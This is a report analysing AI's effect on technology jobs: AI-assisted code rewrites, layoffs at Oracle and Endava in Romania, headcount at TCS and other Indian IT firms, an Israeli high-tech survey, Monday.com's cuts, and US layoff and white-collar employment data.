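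GitHub, which Microsoft owns, did something similar with the software that runs its Copilot coding agent. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the new version has more than 800,000 lines of Rust and took about three and a half months. Stephen Toub, the engineer who led the work, said the AI cost about $120,000 and that he spent three weeks of his own time on it. He thought a whole team would once have needed a year or two. GitHub replaced one component at a time and published 135 releases during the rewrite.

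GitHub promoted this as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. In *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, Jovanović (2026) calls that true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's colleagues reviewed the code and built the parts that connect it to other programs. GitHub and Anthropic also sell AI coding tools, so they benefit from such claims. But the software is in use, and Anthropic has shipped the new Bun in its own product, Claude Code, since June. The two projects suggest that AI can help with more than small pieces of code.

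### Why a fast rewrite does not set the size of a workforce

Rewriting an existing program suits AI agents unusually well because the old program shows exactly what the new one should do, and tests can confirm that it does. With a new product, according to Engineer's Codex, the team has to find out by trial and error how a screen should feel or whether a feature should exist. Agents can write new products too. OpenAI describes three engineers who directed agents to produce about a million lines of code in five months, starting with no human-written code. But people still had to decide what to build, and the number of lines doesn't measure how good those decisions were.

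Programmers also do a lot besides write code. Suppose a team of ten spends 40% of its time writing code, and AI makes that part five times faster. The same work now needs 6.8 people. Even if writing code took no time, the work would need six, because people would still have to talk to customers, choose between designs, check the results and respond when the service fails at night. Block kept about six in ten employees across the whole company, including people who never wrote code. To do everything the old workforce did, each remaining employee would have to get about two-thirds more done. Coding tools alone could hardly achieve that, so AI must also have taken over a lot of other work, or Block must have been overstaffed or stopped doing some things.

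Lower costs can also create work that nobody would have paid for before. Sumner writes that without AI his team would never have done the rewrite and would have kept fixing bugs one by one, so the three years of engineering work he saved would not have gone to engineers anyway. Engineer's Codex expects the same of the long lists of small repairs and postponed ideas that most software teams keep. Faster programming could lead one company to dismiss engineers and another to hire more, depending on whether each has enough such work worth doing.

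Customer support has less room to grow in this way. The number of people who need help depends mainly on how many customers a company has and how often its product goes wrong, and few will ask more questions just because answers cost less to provide. When software handles half of the conversations, the company soon has more support staff than it needs. Salesforce's support department is therefore a more convincing case of AI replacing workers than Block, although Block cut a similar number of jobs and Dorsey made the bolder claim.

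## Romania's IT sector

Romanian IT companies work largely for foreign customers and parent companies, so decisions made abroad can eliminate jobs in Bucharest, Cluj or Iași. The sector reportedly lost more than 2,500 jobs in 2026. It is unclear who produced this figure, which months it covers, or whether it refers to layoffs or a net fall in employees.

### What the figure of 2,500 could mean

The best-documented cuts total far fewer than 2,500. Oracle gave notice to 526 people in Romania in June, and Endava, a London software services company, was preparing in November for about 300 to leave. The Israeli mobile games company Playtika announced 500 to 520 job cuts worldwide in January. Eurofound reports that these affected its teams in Romania, but the number there is unknown.

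| Employer | Announced | Jobs in Romania |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | late 2025 | about 400 |
| Bitdefender (security software) | November 2025 | 125 |
| Playtika | January 2026 | unknown share of 500–520 |
| Oracle | June 2026 | 526 |
| Endava | November 2026 | about 300 |

Oracle and Endava account for about 830 job cuts in 2026, a third of the reported total. Even if all of Playtika's cuts were in Romania, other employers must have cut more than 1,100 jobs for the total to be right. They may have, since many small firms cut a few people at a time without publicity. A count that began in late 2025 would also include Oracle's earlier round and the 125 people Bitdefender planned to dismiss by the end of that year.

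The nearest thing to a sector-wide count is for 2025. *Ce arată analiza datelor pentru 25.000 de companii de IT*, published by ZF Corporate, a subscription service of the newspaper *Ziarul Financiar*, found a net gain of 1,285 jobs that year. Its headline gives 12,478 dismissals and 11,193 hires, which would be a net loss, but the two numbers are probably swapped, because the article explains where the new jobs came from. The 500 firms with the highest turnover added 1,909 jobs, so the other 25,000 or so must have lost about 620 in total.

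The newspaper may have calculated these totals from the average number of employees that Romanian companies report to the finance ministry each year, adding up the increases at firms that grew and the decreases at firms that shrank. The totals would then not count individual dismissals and hires, so a firm that lost 50 people and hired 50 others would add nothing to either one.

Romanian IT firms cut about 11,000 jobs in 2025, but the sector still grew slightly. The 2,500 figure for 2026 would be unremarkable compared with that if it counts layoffs, but if it is a net fall, the sector has gone from growing slowly to shrinking. The labour inspectorate could settle the question, because employers must register employment contracts with it.

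Either way, the loss is only about 1% of the 250,000 IT specialists that Romania is often said to have. Mihai Matei, a vice-president of the software employers' association ANIS, quoted that number at a business event in June 2026 (Income Magazine's *România are circa 250.000 de specialiști în IT*), and the national news agency also put it in a headline (Agerpres' *România are circa 250.000 de specialiști în IT* (2026)). Matei gave no source or year for the estimate, so it could be much older than his speech. "Specialists" may also include programmers at banks and public bodies, who do not work for IT companies. If IT companies employed only 200,000 people, the loss would be 1.25%.

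National figures can hide heavy losses in one city. The news aggregator Informat.ro collected headlines from 2025 about roughly 1,500 officially notified layoffs in Iași, in the north-east. One headline describes a "major reset" in the city's IT industry, but another mentions several companies hurt by the economy, so some of the layoffs may have been in other industries.

### Oracle: a plan made abroad

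A foreign company can employ Romanians directly in a local subsidiary, as Oracle does. Its three main Romanian companies had an average of 4,288 employees in 2025, according to StartupCafe's *Oracle face concedieri în România* (2026). The article puts the number of layoffs at 526, citing the business site Profit.ro, which cited a document. Oracle has not confirmed the number.

Oracle employees in Romania began to hear about the layoffs on the morning of 25 June. A former employee told *Ziarul Financiar* that the cuts were part of a restructuring Oracle had decided on in the previous fiscal year, and that the list of names dated back to the spring. This account, which The Next Web's *Oracle cuts about 500 jobs in Romania as AI restructuring rolls on* (2026) repeats, suggests that Oracle made the decision months before it notified employees.

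The 526 Oracle employees laid off in Romania are in addition to the company's worldwide fall of 21,000, because Oracle counted its staff on 31 May. Those laid off had two months' notice on full pay without having to work, then severance of three to 12 months' salary, depending on length of service. Together with the roughly 400 jobs cut in late 2025, the layoffs equal about a fifth of Oracle's Romanian workforce.

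The Next Web argues that an AI-driven reorganisation first affects the engineering and support work that multinationals place in cheaper countries. Oracle's worldwide figures don't support this, because its American workforce shrank by a larger percentage than its workforce elsewhere in the year to May 2026. However, Romania seems to have fared worse than Oracle's other foreign locations on average.

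The Romanian companies' accounts do little to explain the cuts. Their combined revenue rose 7.5% in 2025 to about 1.79 billion lei (€355 million), but they went from a small profit to a loss of 34.8 million lei. A subsidiary's revenue often depends on what its parent pays for its services, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that customer demand grew. The loss may come from the earlier layoffs. If the 400 people who lost their jobs in 2025 received an average of six months' pay at 15,000 lei a month, severance alone would have cost 36 million lei.

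The trade union confederation BNS has accused Oracle's Romanian subsidiary of avoiding collective bargaining while it lays people off, according to Capital's *Oracle este acuzată că blochează dialogul social*.

### Endava: people without projects

Endava's Romanian staff work on client projects. When a project ends, its engineers go on the "bench", the industry's term for paid employees whose time the company cannot bill to a client. A short spell there is normal. Negrea (2026), in *O mare companie de IT din România concediază sute de angajați*, reports that Endava had about 600 people on the bench in November, many for more than a year and some for 18 months. The company was struggling to find projects that matched their skills and experience.

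The information comes from Doru Șupeală, a commentator who described what Endava had told staff in an online meeting. The company had not publicly announced when people would leave or which cities would be affected, according to Munteanu's *Endava ar putea pierde circa 300 de angajați din România* (2026).

Some of Șupeală's figures are inconsistent. He says the 300 departures are 7.5% of Endava's Romanian staff, which implies a workforce of about 4,000. The 600 people on the bench would then be 15% of it, but he puts their share at about 5%, with a target of less than 2%. One of the figures may refer to the whole company instead of Romania. If 600 is the Romanian number, about 300 people would still have no project after the cut, or 8% of the remaining staff. To meet the 2% target in Romania, Endava would have to find projects for more than 220 of them or dismiss them too.

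Endava's standard offer for leaving by agreement is two months' salary, with more for long service or good results. This is well below Oracle's terms. Someone who has spent 18 months on the bench has cost Endava 18 months' salary without bringing in project revenue, so the company would recover the payment two months after they leave. If an employee refuses, Endava can eliminate the post. As with Microsoft's buyouts, a count of dismissals would not include those who accept.

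An outsourcing company can lose projects long before it cuts jobs. The Endava engineers who had been idle for 12 to 18 months by November 2026 came off their last projects between about May and November 2025, but their departures will appear in the statistics for late 2026 or 2027. Endava had also expanded its Romanian workforce strongly before the restructuring, according to Negrea, so it may have hired for demand that did not last.

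### Is AI the main cause?

Romania's IT industry has had a difficult two years after more than 20 years in which companies kept hiring, according to *Alertă în industria românească de IT*, published by the news site HotNews in July (Barză, 2026). The headline quotes someone saying that whole occupations are being replaced, but adds that AI is not the only cause.

Weaker foreign demand is the best-supported alternative explanation. Outsourcing Today reports that clients are cutting budgets, keeping only essential projects and paying lower rates, and that restructuring at large technology companies has disrupted the flow of work. Turnover at Randstad Digital Romania, an IT services company, fell 23.2% in 2025 to 83.4 million lei (*Randstad Digital Romania Ends 2025 with first Loss in 18 Years*, 2026). That fall could reflect the loss of a single client, but it is consistent with Endava's difficulty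 in finding projects.

Romania's economy was also weak outside IT, and few people would attribute most of that weakness to AI. *Concedierile în România au crescut cu 26% în zece luni* (Dima, 2026) reported that layoffs across all industries rose 26% in the first ten months of 2026, although it was published on 30 October, so its October data must have been incomplete. BusinessForum.ro's *How is AI shaping the future of work in Romania* (2026) reported that manufacturers employed 25,000 fewer people in December 2025 than a year earlier, and that only 0.6% of jobs in the country were vacant, one of the lowest rates in the European Union.

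Romanian programmers have also become more expensive to employ. For years most of them were exempt from Romania's 10% income tax. The government restricted the exemption in late 2023 and abolished it at the start of 2025. A programmer who took home 8,000 lei under the exemption takes home 7,200 without it, and the employer has to raise pay by about 11% to make up the difference, which foreign companies will notice when they compare locations by cost. But the sector still gained jobs in 2025, when the exemption was gone all year, so the tax change alone can hardly explain a sudden fall in 2026.

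There is less evidence that employers moved the work to cheaper countries. Relocation does not directly explain Endava's cut, because the people on the bench had no work to move. Endava's clients could have switched to suppliers in India or elsewhere, but cancelling their projects or doing the work themselves would also have left Endava staff without work. It is not known who, if anyone, took over the work of the 526 at Oracle.

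The effects of AI are hard to separate from those of weak demand in a business that sells its employees' time. Suppose a client pays €400 a day for each of ten engineers, and AI tools let seven of them do the work of all ten. The client's bill falls from €4,000 to €2,800 a day, and the other three engineers remain employed but have no billable work. The supplier's accounts show a 30% drop in revenue from the client, as they would if the client had cut the contract because of a recession or to pay for data centres.

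Some Romanian companies say that AI changes how their teams work more than it shrinks them. Adrian Florian, joint chief executive of Wolfpack Digital, a software developer in Cluj, said he did not see AI as a way to turn a team of ten into a team of three (Grosereanu, 2026, *AI schimbă echipele din IT*). His company uses AI for repetitive tasks, so it does not always need a new employee when the workload grows. If many firms do the same, AI will reduce hiring before it causes layoffs. Florian's account covers only one company, and he has a business interest in reassuring staff and clients.

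The timing suggests that weak demand was the main cause of the cuts at outsourcing companies. The downturn began around 2024, and the Endava engineers who had been idle longest lost their projects by mid-2025, when AI agents could do much less programming than they can now. AI may still explain why those engineers did not find new projects in 2026. Oracle's cuts are more closely linked to AI, because the company was spending on data centres and said that adopting AI had led to job reductions, but it is not known how many of the Romanian jobs AI took over.

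The online retailer eMAG laid off staff in spring 2026 while planning to invest 1.2 billion lei that year. It earmarked 200 million lei of that for AI, according to Eurofound's *eMAG, Internal restructuring in Romania* (2026). That is only a sixth of the total, and logistics was the other main priority, so "cutting jobs to invest in AI" describes the plan poorly.

Valentin Tătaru, chief economist at the bank ING Romania, said in early 2026 that the year was likely to be the low point of the economic cycle and that conditions should improve by 2027. If conditions do improve and foreign clients start spending again, but Romanian outsourcing firms still do not hire, AI will become a much stronger explanation.

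### Pay rises while juniors struggle to get in

IT was still Romania's best-paid field in the first half of 2026. *IT tops sectors in Romania with highest salaries despite layoffs* (Dumitrescu, 2026) cites figures from Salario, a salary comparison service, showing that IT salaries averaged 8,000 lei, up 5% from a year earlier before adjusting for inflation. HotNews, by contrast, described frozen salaries.

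Average pay can rise without anyone getting a raise, because the average depends on who has a job. For example, if a team has eight experienced programmers who earn 9,000 lei each and two juniors who earn 4,000 each, the average is 8,000. If the juniors leave and the company does not replace them, the average rises to 9,000. A fall in junior hiring could therefore account for some of the 5% increase.

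Industry representatives describe a collapse in junior hiring but give no figure for it, according to Capital's *Piața muncii are nevoie de tineri*. Endava's planned cuts also include young people from its own recruitment programme, EndavaX. BusinessForum.ro reported that companies had already moved from hiring in volume to looking for specialists by early 2026.

AI is a more convincing cause of junior developers' difficulties than of the layoffs as a whole. Juniors used to learn by writing simple code, tests and documentation, which AI tools now do quickly. The tools also increase the need for people who can judge the result. Victor Motogna, head of engineering at Wolfpack Digital, told Grosereanu that his teams write less by hand but check and decide more, which takes experience that beginners lack. Weak demand hurts juniors too, since a company whose experienced engineers are waiting for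 projects has little reason to recruit beginners.

Romania's cyber security directorate reported an acute shortage of IT and security specialists in its assessment for 2025 (Dumitrescu, 2026, *Romania faces shortage of IT and cybersecurity specialists, report shows*). This shortage can exist alongside layoffs because a programmer who has spent years on one client's old system cannot simply take a security job.

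Corina Vasile, the executive director of ANIS, wants the state to encourage companies to hire juniors, by sharing the cost or issuing vouchers. She expects the sector to keep growing, though more slowly without favourable policies. She also expects layoffs to continue as some jobs disappear and others emerge. She asked the government for more predictability, especially to support investment. Capital presents her proposal in the context of the industry's loss of tax breaks.

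The economic case for such a subsidy is reasonable. A company pays to train a beginner, but a competitor can hire that person two years later. Juniors' routine work has helped pay for their training. If AI does that work instead, each company has more reason to leave training to others, and the country could run short of experienced engineers in the 2030s.

The state could also pay for jobs that companies would have created anyway. If it supports 100 hires and 60 of them would have happened without help, each additional job costs two and a half times the subsidy per person. ANIS represents the employers who would receive the money, so its support for the idea doesn't indicate how large this effect would be. A voucher limited to new junior posts would be narrower than the old tax exemption, which also covered experienced, highly paid programmers. But it would do little for a company like Endava,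 which already employs hundreds of people it has no projects for.

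## Technology jobs in India and Israel

India's big IT companies mostly work on software for foreign clients. The five largest employ more than a million people. Israel's high-tech companies mainly develop their own products. Employment at India's five largest IT companies and in Israel's high-tech sector was growing in 2026, despite well-publicised layoffs in both countries in 2025 and 2026.

### TCS: a cut of 12,000 and a much larger fall

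In July 2025 the chief executive of Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest IT services company, announced that the company would cut 2% of its workforce, about 12,000 people. Republic World's *Tata Consultancy Services Q2 FY 26 Results Out* attributed the cuts to outdated skills and to staff at certain levels whom TCS could not redeploy.

By the end of September 2025, TCS had 19,755 fewer employees than in June, its largest quarterly fall ever, according to Informist (2025). *TCS headcount falls by nearly 20,000 in Q2 FY26* (Jaswal, 2025) reports that NITES, an IT employees' group, accused the company of underreporting its job cuts.

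The larger figure, 19,755, includes attrition, so the gap between it and 12,000 does not prove that accusation. About 13.3% of TCS's IT services staff had left voluntarily over the previous year. In a workforce of 600,000, that would be about 20,000 people a quarter, so TCS could have shrunk by that much by hiring nobody. It could also have laid off well over 12,000 and replaced most of those who resigned.

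The table combines figures from TCS's *Tata Consultancy Services declares Q1 FY26 results* (2025), Informist, TCS (2026) and Dhruvaraj's *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers* (2026). The March figure is the September 2026 total minus net hiring over the previous six months.

| End of month | TCS employees | Change from previous row |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 613,069 | |
| September 2025 | 593,314 | −19,755 |
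| March 2026 | 584,519 | −8,795 |
| June 2026 | 593,798 | +9,279 |
| September 2026 | 598,056 | +4,258 |

TCS's headcount rose in each of the first three quarters of 2026, so it must have been lowest around the end of 2025. By then the company had lost at least 28,500 people in six months, more than twice the announced cut. By September 2026, its headcount had recovered by about half that number.

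In the quarter to June 2026, TCS had 2.7% more revenue in dollars and 3.1% fewer employees than a year earlier, so its revenue per employee rose by about 6%. AI may have contributed, but dismissing people who had no client work would also raise revenue per employee.

### The other large companies

India's five largest IT services companies added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, up from 3,097 in the same months of 2025, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). TCS accounted for most of the increase, adding 13,537 employees. The other four (Infosys, HCLTech, Wipro and Tech Mahindra) added about 2,500 combined. Infosys grew by 4,480 and Tech Mahindra by 1,928 between July and September, while Wipro's headcount dropped sharply.

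The 2025 figure was also unusually low because TCS's headcount fell by 19,755 in one quarter. Without that drop, the five companies would have added about 22,900 people in the 2025 period, more than they did in 2026.

Gaurav Vasu, who runs the research firm UnearthInsight, told Business Standard that the five companies would add fewer than 30,000 to 40,000 people over the financial year, the lowest number in a decade. He calculates that headcount would grow by 3% to 4%, roughly in line with industry revenue growth of 2% to 4%, and calls the relationship between the two "largely still linear". If AI let these companies do much more work with the same staff, revenue should grow faster than headcount, unless they passed the gains on to clients by charging less.

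### Why faster work can hurt a company that sells hours

IT services companies have traditionally charged clients for the hours their engineers work, at a rate the contract sets for each type of engineer. To grow, a company has to have more engineers on paid work or charge more for each of them.

Suppose a project takes 10,000 hours, the client pays $30 an hour, and each hour costs the supplier $20. AI tools then reduce the work to 7,000 hours.

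| | Before AI | With AI, billed by the hour | With AI, fixed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 10,000 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Client pays | $300,000 | $210,000 | $300,000 |
| Supplier's cost | $200,000 | $140,000 | $140,000 |
| Supplier's profit | $100,000 | $70,000 | $160,000 |

Under hourly billing the supplier loses 30% of its revenue, as in the Romanian example, and would need to sell 43% more work to make up the difference. If it also keeps paying its engineers for the other 3,000 hours, its profit falls to $10,000.

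A supplier paid a fixed price has a reason to use AI as much as possible, but it may keep the savings only until the contract ends. By then the client knows the work takes less time, and competitors can offer a lower price. Some companies instead charge for a result, such as each customer query resolved. According to Outlook Business' *TCS Q2 Remains Flat*, TCS is relying partly on such "outcome-based models" to reach an operating margin of 26% to 28%.

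Its margin was 24% in the quarter to September 2026. India's big IT companies mostly maintained or improved their margins in that quarter, helped by AI-led productivity measures (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures*). But stable margins do not show that the billing model is safe. In the example, the supplier's margin stays at a third after AI, even though it loses 30% of its work.

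TCS's revenue rose only 0.2% from the previous quarter, to $7.642 billion, according to EconoTimes' *TCS Reports $3.1 Billion Annualized AI Revenue, More Than 10% of Sales* (2026). The slow growth could be due to lower prices, shorter projects or clients with less money to spend. EconoTimes also cites a report that the broker Kotak Neo expects AI-related pressure on prices to ease.

### The study behind "no widespread displacement"

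In June 2026 a story on global layoffs by the news agency IANS cited an unnamed "recent report" that generative AI was reorganising work in India's IT sector without displacing many people. IANS's *India's IT sector successfully navigates GenAI transition*, published in February, used almost the same words and attributed the finding to OpenAI and the Indian Council for Research on International Economic Relations (ICRIER), a research institute in Delhi.

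For *AI and Jobs*, Mishra, Kedia and colleagues (2026) surveyed 651 people at 620 companies in ten cities between November 2025 and January 2026. About a tenth of those they approached took part. The idea came from discussions with OpenAI staff, and OpenAI supported the work. OpenAI sells AI, so it has an interest in a reassuring result, though ICRIER says it accepts no corporate funding that conflicts with its own research agenda.

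Asked how AI had changed their hiring, 65% of respondents said their organisation was hiring fewer people, and 24% said it was hiring more. Over the previous two years, entry-level employment had fallen at 55% of the companies and risen at 35%. Mid-level employment had fallen at 25% and risen at 42%, while senior employment had mostly stayed the same.

Mishra and colleagues say that hiring has slowed but the workforce has not shrunk. Their main evidence for total employment is an official household survey that shows jobs in computer programming and consultancy rising from 3.8 million in 2021–22 to 5.2 million in 2023–24. Those figures end before AI agents could do much programming, and they do not cover 2025. The company survey cannot show how much total employment changed that year either, because it records only whether employment rose or fell, so a company that hired five fewer people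 counts the same as one that hired 5,000 fewer.

The study's best evidence against replacement is that respondents reported rising demand for the workers most exposed to AI, software developers and analysts, whose work it can do or speed up. They reported falling demand for human resources and legal staff, whose work they considered less exposed. This could mean that AI makes programmers more valuable. The researchers acknowledge another possible explanation, that companies are using AI mainly in areas where they already had more work than they could handle.

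Mishra and colleagues also asked about the divisions of each company that AI had affected most. In 38% of these divisions, the team had shrunk while its output had grown. They take this as a sign that AI is helping workers rather than displacing them, but replacing workers with AI could also produce this result.

IANS repeated a broader claim than the survey supports. By January 2026, most respondents did not describe mass layoffs, but many of their companies were hiring less because of AI, especially at entry level.

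### Graduates are still joining the largest companies

Hiring at the largest companies since then does not show a collapse in graduate jobs. TCS made 25,000 offers to graduates for the financial year that began in April 2026, and about 24,000 had joined by the end of September. Infosys hired 8,000 in the same six months and expects to reach 20,000 by March. Wipro has recruited only 1,000 from engineering colleges but hopes to at least match the previous year's 7,500.

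TCS's headcount grew by only 13,537 while those 24,000 graduates were joining, so about 10,500 more people must have left than the company hired with experience. Some of those who left may have been recent graduates.

Neeti Sharma, who runs the staffing company TeamLease Digital, told Business Standard that layoffs exceeded replacement hiring particularly among people with five to 12 years of experience in software maintenance, manual testing and technical support, where AI is reducing routine work. Hiring for AI, cloud, cybersecurity and specialised engineering was growing by about 16% a year, although overall IT hiring had fallen by 3%. People who lose maintenance, testing and support jobs may not have the skills for the roles that are growing.

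Her account conflicts with the ICRIER survey, which found that entry-level staff fared worst and mid-level staff did well. The survey ended in January, before TCS took on its 24,000 graduates, and only 14% of respondents worked at companies with more than 10,000 employees. The largest companies may also prefer graduates because they are cheaper. A company that has to charge clients less for routine work can protect its profit by giving that work to a graduate with AI tools instead of someone with eight years' experience.

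TCS was also short of some skills. It used more subcontractors in the quarter to September and deliberately kept more staff without a project assignment to meet future demand. Endava, in contrast, was trying to reduce the number of unassigned staff in Romania.

### What 289 Israeli companies reported

The best recent evidence on Israel comes from the Israel Innovation Authority's *High-Tech Employment Survey* (2026). The authority, a government agency that supports technology companies, surveyed about 500 businesses in late June with the consulting firm Zviran. Of these, 289 were high-tech companies, which together employed about 130,000 people, or about 31% of the 424,000 who worked in the sector in the first quarter.

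In the first half of 2026 the high-tech companies on average hired the equivalent of 8% of their staff, laid off 2.8% and lost 4.3% to resignations. That implies their staff grew by about 0.9%, although each average covers only the companies that reported that kind of change. The layoff rate was similar to that of late 2025.

Layoff rates varied widely around the average. Software companies laid off 6.6% of their employees, compared with 1.1% at hardware companies. The authority notes that demand for chips and computing equipment is helping some hardware makers, while AI is increasing competition among software companies. Companies with 50 to 200 employees laid off 8.7%, more than five times the rate at companies with over 2,000. Many of these smaller companies make software, so the differences by size and by product partly overlap.

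The companies' plans had become more cautious since the previous survey, and more of them mentioned AI.

| Israeli high-tech companies | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Planned hiring over the next six months, as a share of staff | 7.2% | 5.9% |
| Companies expecting to hire less than in the previous six months | 23% | 37% |
| Planned layoffs as a share of staff, at companies planning broad cuts | 4.1% | 6.4% |
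| Companies naming efficiency as a reason for past broad layoffs | 26% | 28% |
| Companies naming AI as a reason for past broad layoffs | 5% | 7% |
| Companies that had reduced hiring because of AI | 3% | 10% |
| Companies planning layoffs that reported any influence of AI on them | 29% | 50% |

AI was a minor reason for past layoffs, and companies named efficiency four times as often. But "efficiency" could include savings from AI, as "restructuring" can in Challenger's count. As in India, AI had affected hiring at more companies than it had affected layoffs.

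The survey's summary describes the 50% in the last row as a substantial effect, but only 17% of the companies planning layoffs reported a significant influence, while 33% reported some. These percentages exclude companies that were not planning layoffs.

The way the authority asked its questions may explain part of the gap between 7% and 50%. It first asked about hiring and layoffs, then listed AI among several possible reasons for past layoffs, and only at the end asked directly how AI affected future plans. This order should have kept mentions of AI from influencing the earlier answers, but a direct question about AI is likely to lead more people to say that it matters.

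The survey has no results for junior staff. Lower hiring usually hurts beginners most because they have no job to keep. But the authority also suggests that some companies are replacing long-serving employees with people used to working with AI. This could help younger applicants.

### Monday.com changes its product and cuts a fifth of its staff

Monday.com is an Israeli company whose software helps teams plan and track their work. On 22 July 2026 it announced that it would lay off about 620 people (20% of its staff), including about 350 in Israel, according to Globes' *monday.com to lay off 620, as it adapts to AI*.

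Monday.com attributed the layoffs to its shift, over nine months, from software that manages work to a platform on which AI agents do some of it. Kovar (2026), in *‘Painful Decision’*, quotes co-chief executive Eran Zinman as writing that the company did not make the decision "to reduce costs or replace people with AI". He wanted fewer layers of management, smaller teams with more authority, and staff who worked more closely with customers. The company would keep hiring in important areas and reinvest "the vast majority of the savings".

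The company also had a financial reason to cut jobs. Ynet's *Monday.com cuts 20% of workforce in AI overhaul* reported that its shares had fallen about 50% since the start of the year as investors worried that AI would hurt software companies. Monday.com raised its operating margin forecast on the day it announced the cuts, according to Benzinga's *monday.com Slashes 20% of Jobs to Double Down on AI* (2026). This is consistent with Zinman's comments, which allowed for keeping some of the savings. If each job cost $150,000 a year, cutting 620 jobs would save $93 million, about 6% of the company's revenue. A lasting margin increase of close to six percentage points would suggest that the company had kept most of the money.

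Monday.com's layoffs look most like a response to a market disrupted by AI, a type of layoff that Roger Lee also includes in his list of AI layoffs. Zinman could be right that AI didn't replace anyone, even though the company probably wouldn't have made these cuts without AI.

Monday.com's shares began to recover three months before its layoffs, and other software companies' shares partly recovered too. *Layoffs and AI agents lift monday.com 80% since April* (Globes, 2026) nevertheless credits the layoffs in its headline with part of the rise. In November the company reported a 19% rise in third-quarter revenue, but its founders warned that the move to AI would cause operational difficulties in the near term, according to Globes.

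### Who benefits from the hours that AI saves

If AI saves 3,000 hours on a project that TCS bills by the hour, the client pays less and TCS has to find other work for its engineers. Monday.com keeps the benefit when its own engineers save that much time, and it can either build more features or employ fewer engineers. A supplier that bills by the hour has much less choice, because its clients decide how many hours to buy.

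A product company is more exposed through its customers. Business software companies often charge per user. If a customer needs only 70 employees instead of 100 because AI agents do part of the work, it buys 70 licences, and the software company loses 30% of its revenue from that customer. Monday.com changed its pricing when it moved to AI agents, which may partly protect it from such losses.

Layoff trackers are likely to miss more of AI's effect on jobs in India than in Israel, because Indian companies may respond mainly by hiring fewer people. TCS loses 13.3% of its staff to voluntary departures each year, so it could shrink by tens of thousands without laying anyone off. Resignations at the Israeli companies ran at about 8.6% a year, and many of the companies are small, so a sudden change of strategy is more likely to require layoffs.

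The contrast between the two countries is only partial. In the Israeli survey, 35% of the high-tech companies were subsidiaries or branches of foreign firms, and many foreign companies have their own engineering centres in India. Employees there work on the parent company's products and depend on its budget, as Oracle's staff in India found when the company cut jobs in March.

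## What employment data show about AI and tech jobs

Most of the largest technology employers are based in the United States, where official monthly statistics showed no general rise in layoffs across the economy in 2026. But several studies found that people, especially the young, were having more trouble getting hired in AI-exposed occupations, where AI can do or speed up a large share of the tasks.

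### Layoffs across the economy were slightly down

The main official source on layoffs is the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS). Each month the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks a sample of employers how many people they hired, how many resigned and how many they dismissed. The survey counts people when they leave, so PayPal's cuts would enter it gradually over two to three years. It also covers small employers whose layoffs don't make the news. But its "layoffs and discharges" category includes temporary layoffs and dismissals for poor performance as well as permanent job cuts, according to USAFacts' *How many people are laid off in the each month?* (2026).

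Employers laid off or discharged 12.1 million people from January to July 2026, 1.4% fewer than in the same months of 2025. The July figure was 1.67 million, or 1% of everyone employed. Irwin (2026) reported in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that the rate was still 1% in October, close to historic lows.

Even heavy cuts at technology companies barely change the national total. Challenger counted 149,023 announced technology cuts through July, equal to 1.2% of the 12.1 million, though some of those people worked abroad or had not yet left. Nickelsburg (2026), in *Washington state tech layoffs are second highest in the country*, cites a lower count from the workforce data company Revelio Labs of about 6,000 technology layoffs a month, up from an average of 2,000 between 2015 and 2019. That increase adds only about 0.2% to the national total.

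In July the layoff rate in the information sector was above its average for the previous three years, while the rates in construction, manufacturing, retail and finance were below theirs. The information sector only roughly matches the technology industry. It includes film studios, newspapers and telephone companies as well as software publishers, but excludes computer systems design, the category for many IT services firms, which is part of professional services. In Washington state, employers had laid off more than 4,000 information-sector workers by mid-May, a faster pace than in 2024 and 2025, according to Nickelsburg.

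The unemployment rate can also be low when hiring is weak, because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. The national rate fell to 4.0% in November even though the economy lost 6,000 jobs. Rainey (2026) explains in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the labour force shrank by about 178,000 that month and by 1 million over the year. The Labor Department also cut its earlier figures for September and October by 78,000 jobs, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

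Economists disagreed about what the slow job growth meant. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics thought that employers could not add many jobs because most people who wanted one already had one. Manufacturing gained 13,000 jobs in November, which Rainey attributed partly to AI investment.

### The 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs

The Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* with the non-profit RAISE US in November 2026. According to the summary in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), its main finding is that the United States has about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than earlier growth would predict. If the trend from 2005 to 2019 had continued, there would now be about 33.4 million of these jobs, compared with the actual figure of about 31.9 million.

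White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. White-collar employment is about 1.5 million below its trend, but 800,000 of that shortfall is projected growth that didn't happen. The decline of 700,000 is more certain because it doesn't depend on a forecast.

The forecast is sensitive to small errors. If underlying annual growth after 2019 was half a percentage point lower than the trend used in the forecast, the expected number of jobs would be about 1.1 million lower, and most of the gap would disappear. An ageing population, for example, could have slowed white-collar job growth even without AI or a recession.

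According to the researchers, the missing workers "aren't being laid off" but were never hired. Resignation rates make this plausible. In October, 2.1% of American employees resigned. At that rate, about 670,000 white-collar workers would resign every month, while the decline since April 2023 has averaged roughly 17,000 a month. Employers could have produced the whole decline by not replacing one in 40 workers who resigned. White-collar workers probably resign less often than average, but even at half the rate, employers would have needed to leave only one in 20 unreplaced.

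Job postings also suggest less demand for entry-level workers. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. Across the broader economy, the share hardly changed. The fall is modest, and the average it is measured against includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022.

The researchers caution that AI may not explain the whole shortfall, and say higher interest rates and the reversal of pandemic hiring may also have contributed. RAISE US promotes training for an economy with more AI and is backed by about two dozen large companies and philanthropies, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026). It therefore has a reason to draw attention to the problem, though its caution about the causes makes its findings more credible.

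### The Stanford study of young workers

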